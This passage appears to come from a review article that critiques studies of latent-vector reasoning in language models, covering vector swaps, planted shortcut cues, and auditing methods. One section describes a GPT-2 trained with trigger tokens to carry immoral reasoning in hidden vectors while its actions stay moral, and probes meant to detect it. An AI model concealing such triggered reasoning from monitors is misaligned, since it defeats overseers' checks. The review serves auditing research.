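Zhang and colleagues concluded that the vectors are placeholders and that the model does its reasoning elsewhere. The stable accuracy supports this for MMLU, but the vectors affected the answers more than accuracy alone shows. In LLaMA 3 8B, the swap changed about 179 answers, but accuracy barely changed because corrections and new errors almost cancelled out.

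The choice of training data also weakens the conclusion. The researchers had taught these models to use latent vectors by training them on ProntoQA, a set of logic problems about made-up categories. Hao and colleagues had already found that GPT-2 scored 99.9 percent on ProntoQA after the same staged training without any vectors. Training on ProntoQA may therefore have done little to make the models depend on the vectors, and MMLU tests quite different knowledge.

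In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful requests in the hidden states. They then shifted the hidden states just enough that the probe no longer recognised the request, and counted how often the model's response changed as intended. In LLaMA 3 8B, this worked 50 percent of the time when they shifted the written reasoning and 5 percent when they shifted the latent vectors. The difference was similar in LLaMA 2 7B but much smaller in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the rates were 11.9 percent for written reasoning and 9.6 percent for latent vectors. When they tried to make responses sound happier in a similar test, shifting the written reasoning worked better in all four models.

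Five written steps usually contain dozens of tokens, while the latent reasoning had only five positions to shift. Some of the difference could therefore come from how many positions were shifted. Shifting five written tokens at a time would be a fairer comparison.

### Do the vectors encourage shortcuts?

Zhang and colleagues also planted cues in the training data of LLaMA 3 8B. In the first experiment, they rearranged MMLU questions so that option C was correct in about 75 percent of the training examples, then tested the model on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly. About 70 percent of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30 percent after training on the original questions. A model with no preference would choose C in 25 percent of its wrong answers.

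But accuracy fell only slightly, so the model probably chose C mostly on questions it would have got wrong anyway. The shortcut is real, but the 70 percent figure covers only the model's errors, so it is weak evidence of how often the cue overrode a correct answer.

The second experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4o wrote a passage of at least 400 words about each correct answer, without identifying it as the answer. If the answer was a city, for example, the passage might describe the city's culture. One model trained with these passages before the questions, and another trained without them.

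The model trained with passages scored nearly 100 percent when the passage described the right answer, almost 0 when it described a wrong answer, and 13 percent without a passage. The model trained without passages scored slightly above 60 percent in all three cases. Few experiments in this field show a model relying so completely on a cue.

Zhang and colleagues blame latent reasoning for the model's reliance on the passage, but they did not train a model with written reasoning for equally long on the same passages. Their evidence is that the passage caused about 20 percent of the errors they counted after a first epoch (a full pass through the data) of purely written reasoning, and nearly all of them from the second epoch, when the first latent vector replaced a written step. But the second epoch was also another pass through data in which the passage always indicated the answer, and that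 extra training could have produced the same increase with written reasoning.

Any model could learn to name whatever the passage describes, because that rule always gave the right answer in training. The original classifier for professors and nurses had no latent reasoning, but it relied on gender in the same way. The experiments show that latent reasoning does not prevent shortcuts, but they don't show that it causes or worsens them.

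A model trained in stages to reason in latent vectors might still learn to answer by copying a name from the passage. With written reasoning, the loss also covers the steps, and a model can't write sensible steps just by copying a name. Staged training gradually removes the steps from the loss until only the answer is left. Researchers could train three versions of a model for the same number of epochs, one with written steps, one with latent vectors and one with placeholder tokens. If the versions with latent vectors and placeholder tokens relied on the passage equally, the missing written steps would explain that reliance better than the vectors would.

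The two halves of Zhang and colleagues' argument are also in some tension. If the answer hardly depends on the vectors, it is unclear how the vectors could strengthen a shortcut. Swapping vectors between prompts with and without the passage would show whether they carry the cue, but the team swapped vectors in models trained on ProntoQA, not in the ones with planted cues. The researchers call their explanation of the shortcuts largely speculative.

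### Other interventions on the vectors

Aswal and colleagues tested how a trained GPT-2 model answers without its hidden vectors. They included a version of COCONUT that mixed examples from different stages throughout training.

| Training method | ProsQA | ProsQA, vectors removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCONUT | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| COCONUT with mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
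| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Placeholder tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

The models hardly needed the vectors on ProsQA, except in the version with mixed stages, but ordinary COCONUT and CODI needed them on GSM8K. Hao and colleagues similarly found that placeholder tokens were enough for ProsQA but not for arithmetic.

Removing the vectors can also lower accuracy by giving the model an unfamiliar input format. This probably explains part of COCONUT's drop, since its 7.7 percent is well below the 16.5 percent that Hao and colleagues got from a GPT-2 trained to answer directly. The version with mixed stages did better without vectors, possibly because its training had continued to include written reasoning and it reverted to that.

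In another test on GSM8K, Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one problem but replaced the hidden states at all the latent positions with those from a second problem. In both versions of COCONUT and in CODI, this moved the output strongly towards the second problem's answer. On ProsQA, the same replacement had no effect.

In a more extreme test on ProsQA, they identified the directions in each vector to which the loss was most sensitive and amplified them by a factor of up to 100. In COCONUT, this changed many more answers than amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues therefore argue that influence is a matter of degree. The test shows that the vectors can affect the answer, but a hundredfold amplification is weak evidence of how much they do so in normal use.

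Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) viewed the vectors much more favourably in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters with both methods, mostly on mathematics. A linear map predicted the hidden states of written steps from the latent vectors fairly well, and they call the vectors faithful encodings of the reasoning. This is evidence that the vectors contain the information, but placeholder tokens may contain it too.

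Their interventions give mixed support. Removing all the vectors changed 10.7 percent of answers. Slightly shifting one early vector in the direction that made the correct answer more likely changed 24.1 percent. But replacing the whole sequence of vectors with the sequence from another question changed only 2.5 percent, while doing the same with written reasoning changed 95 percent.

Chang and colleagues describe this replacement as a successful transfer of a plan because 48.3 percent of the changes were toward the other question's answer. If the alternative was a change away from that answer, 48.3 percent is no better than chance. The adjustment to one vector is stronger evidence that the vectors can steer the output, but the researchers used the correct answer to choose the direction of the adjustment. Similar adjustments intended to improve the models raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.8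 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both found that replacing a question's vectors with another question's rarely changes the answer, but they drew opposite conclusions about what the vectors are. Aswal and colleagues found that a similar replacement had a large effect, but in a much smaller model doing arithmetic. A model with 8 billion parameters may solve more of a problem directly from the prompt than a smaller one, though the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this. An auditor therefore has to test whether a cue acts through the vectors for each model and task.

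### Detecting a trigger in the vectors

Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, asks whether a probe can detect bad reasoning in latent vectors when the answer looks fine. The study trained GPT-2 with COCONUT's stages on 10,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. Two special tokens in the prompt controlled what the model learned:

- With neither token, or with only the second, both the reasoning and the action were moral.
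- With only the first token, the reasoning was immoral but the action was moral.
- With both tokens, the reasoning and the action were immoral.

The trained model chose immoral actions in 87.6 percent of test cases when both tokens were present, and moral actions in 92 to 94 percent otherwise. Ramjee then trained a probe on each latent vector to distinguish prompts with both tokens from prompts with only the second. He tested whether each probe could also distinguish prompts with only the first token from prompts with neither, two cases in which the model's actions were nearly always moral. Accuracy fell from 89.4 percent on the first vector to 58.3 percent on the sixth.

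Ramjee interprets this as an immoral plan that the model forms early and later suppresses. But in both comparisons, the first token is present on one side and absent on the other. A probe could succeed by detecting a trace of that token in the vectors, even if no immoral reasoning took place, and the trace could fade over six steps. A third token that always appeared with moral reasoning and moral actions would be a good control. If the probe also reacted to that token, it would be detecting tokens rather than immoral reasoning.

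Even if the probe does detect immoral reasoning, that reasoning may not be what produces the action. The first token stays in the prompt, so the model can attend to it directly when it writes the answer. Swapping the vectors between prompts with and without that token would help show whether the token affects the answer through the vectors or directly. A probe like this could still be useful for finding a known cue in the vectors, which would be a reason to run an intervention.

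### Testing a cue without reading the steps

Editing the input, such as removing the site tag from a review, works just as well when the model reasons in hidden vectors. The model recomputes its vectors for each version, so the difference in output includes any effect that passes through them. For a one-word verdict, one run of each version is enough, because the vectors involve no random choices. The test still needs a sham edit as a control.

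An auditor can also measure how much a cue, such as a tag in a review, affects the answer directly and how much it does so through the hidden vectors. To measure the direct effect, the auditor stores the vectors from the review without the tag and inserts them after the review with the tag. Inserting the vectors from the tagged review after the untagged one measures the indirect effect. Suppose the tag raises the log-odds of "positive" by 2.0 in total, but by only 0.3 when the vectors come from the untagged review. Then most of the effect depends on the vectors. This test is more precise than exchanging vectors between unrelated questions because the two prompts differ only in the cue.

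Training on copies with the tag switched also needs no access to the reasoning. Removing sparse features would take more work. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text may represent the hidden reasoning vectors poorly, so someone would have to check or retrain it first.

### Carrying a penalty through the vectors

Latent reasoning has one advantage over written reasoning for correcting a model, because gradients can pass through hidden vectors. An explanation penalty requires the gradient of the answer with respect to the marked part of the prompt. When a model writes its reasoning, picking a token breaks the gradient's path through the text. A small change in the prompt's embeddings usually leaves the chosen token the same, so the gradient doesn't include any effect the prompt has on the answer by changing the written reasoning. One can estimate that effect by sampling many texts, but this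 is slow and noisy.

Latent vectors leave the path intact. Hao and colleagues point out that they are fully differentiable, and COCONUT's own training depends on this. If $s$ is the score for the answer, $e$ is the embedding of a marked token and $z_1,\dots,z_K$ are the latent vectors, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{ds}{de}=\frac{\partial s}{\partial e}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_k}\,\frac{dz_k}{de}.$$

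The first term is the direct route from the prompt to the answer, and the sum covers every route through the vectors, including those that pass from one vector to the next.

Suppose $t$ is 1 if the tag is present and 0 if not. A model with latent reasoning computes $z=2t$ and gives "positive" a score of $0.5t+1.5z$. A second model, with written reasoning, writes "This site's reviews are usually favourable" if $2t>1$, and its score for "positive" is $0.5t$, plus 3 if it wrote that sentence. Removing the tag lowers the score by 3.5 in both models. The gradient of the score with respect to $t$ is $0.5+1.5\times2=3.5$ for the latent model but only 0.5 for the second model, because a slightly smaller $t$ produces the same sentence. A penalty on this gradient would do little to reduce the second model's reliance on the tag.

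The penalty that Ross and colleagues proposed for marked inputs can still be computed without knowing what the vectors mean. The marks have to stay on the prompt, because penalising the gradient with respect to the vectors would discourage the model from using its reasoning at all, whether or not that reasoning depended on the tag. The software must also let gradients pass through the vectors, or the penalty will cover only the prompt's direct effect on the answer.

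The penalty is harder to compute here than for a model that answers at once, because the vectors have to be computed one after another and the penalty requires taking the gradient of a gradient through the whole sequence. Shen and colleagues warn that even ordinary training may become difficult, because the gradient has to pass back through six or more steps to reach the first vector. The penalty would also still have its earlier weaknesses, such as flat spots where the gradient is small but the effect is large.

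A brief search found no published test of a penalty on marked input that passes through latent vectors. The two closest studies use gradients to examine the vectors but do not follow those gradients back to the prompt. *GradCuit* (2026) calculates how sensitive each token of the generated text is to the latent vectors in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and finds the highest sensitivity for connecting words such as "because" and "therefore". When Aswal and colleagues removed the directions to which the loss was most sensitive, accuracy on GSM8K fell, but removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that gradients can identify what matters in the vectors, at least on arithmetic.

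The HotpotQA passages would make a good first test. Researchers could mark each passage as irrelevant and train three models: one with the full penalty, one with a penalty that stops at the vectors, and one with the full penalty applied to an equally long, unrelated passage instead. They could test all three with passages about wrong answers, where Zhang and colleagues' model scored almost 0. If the first model did clearly better than the second, carrying the penalty through the vectors would be worth the extra computation.
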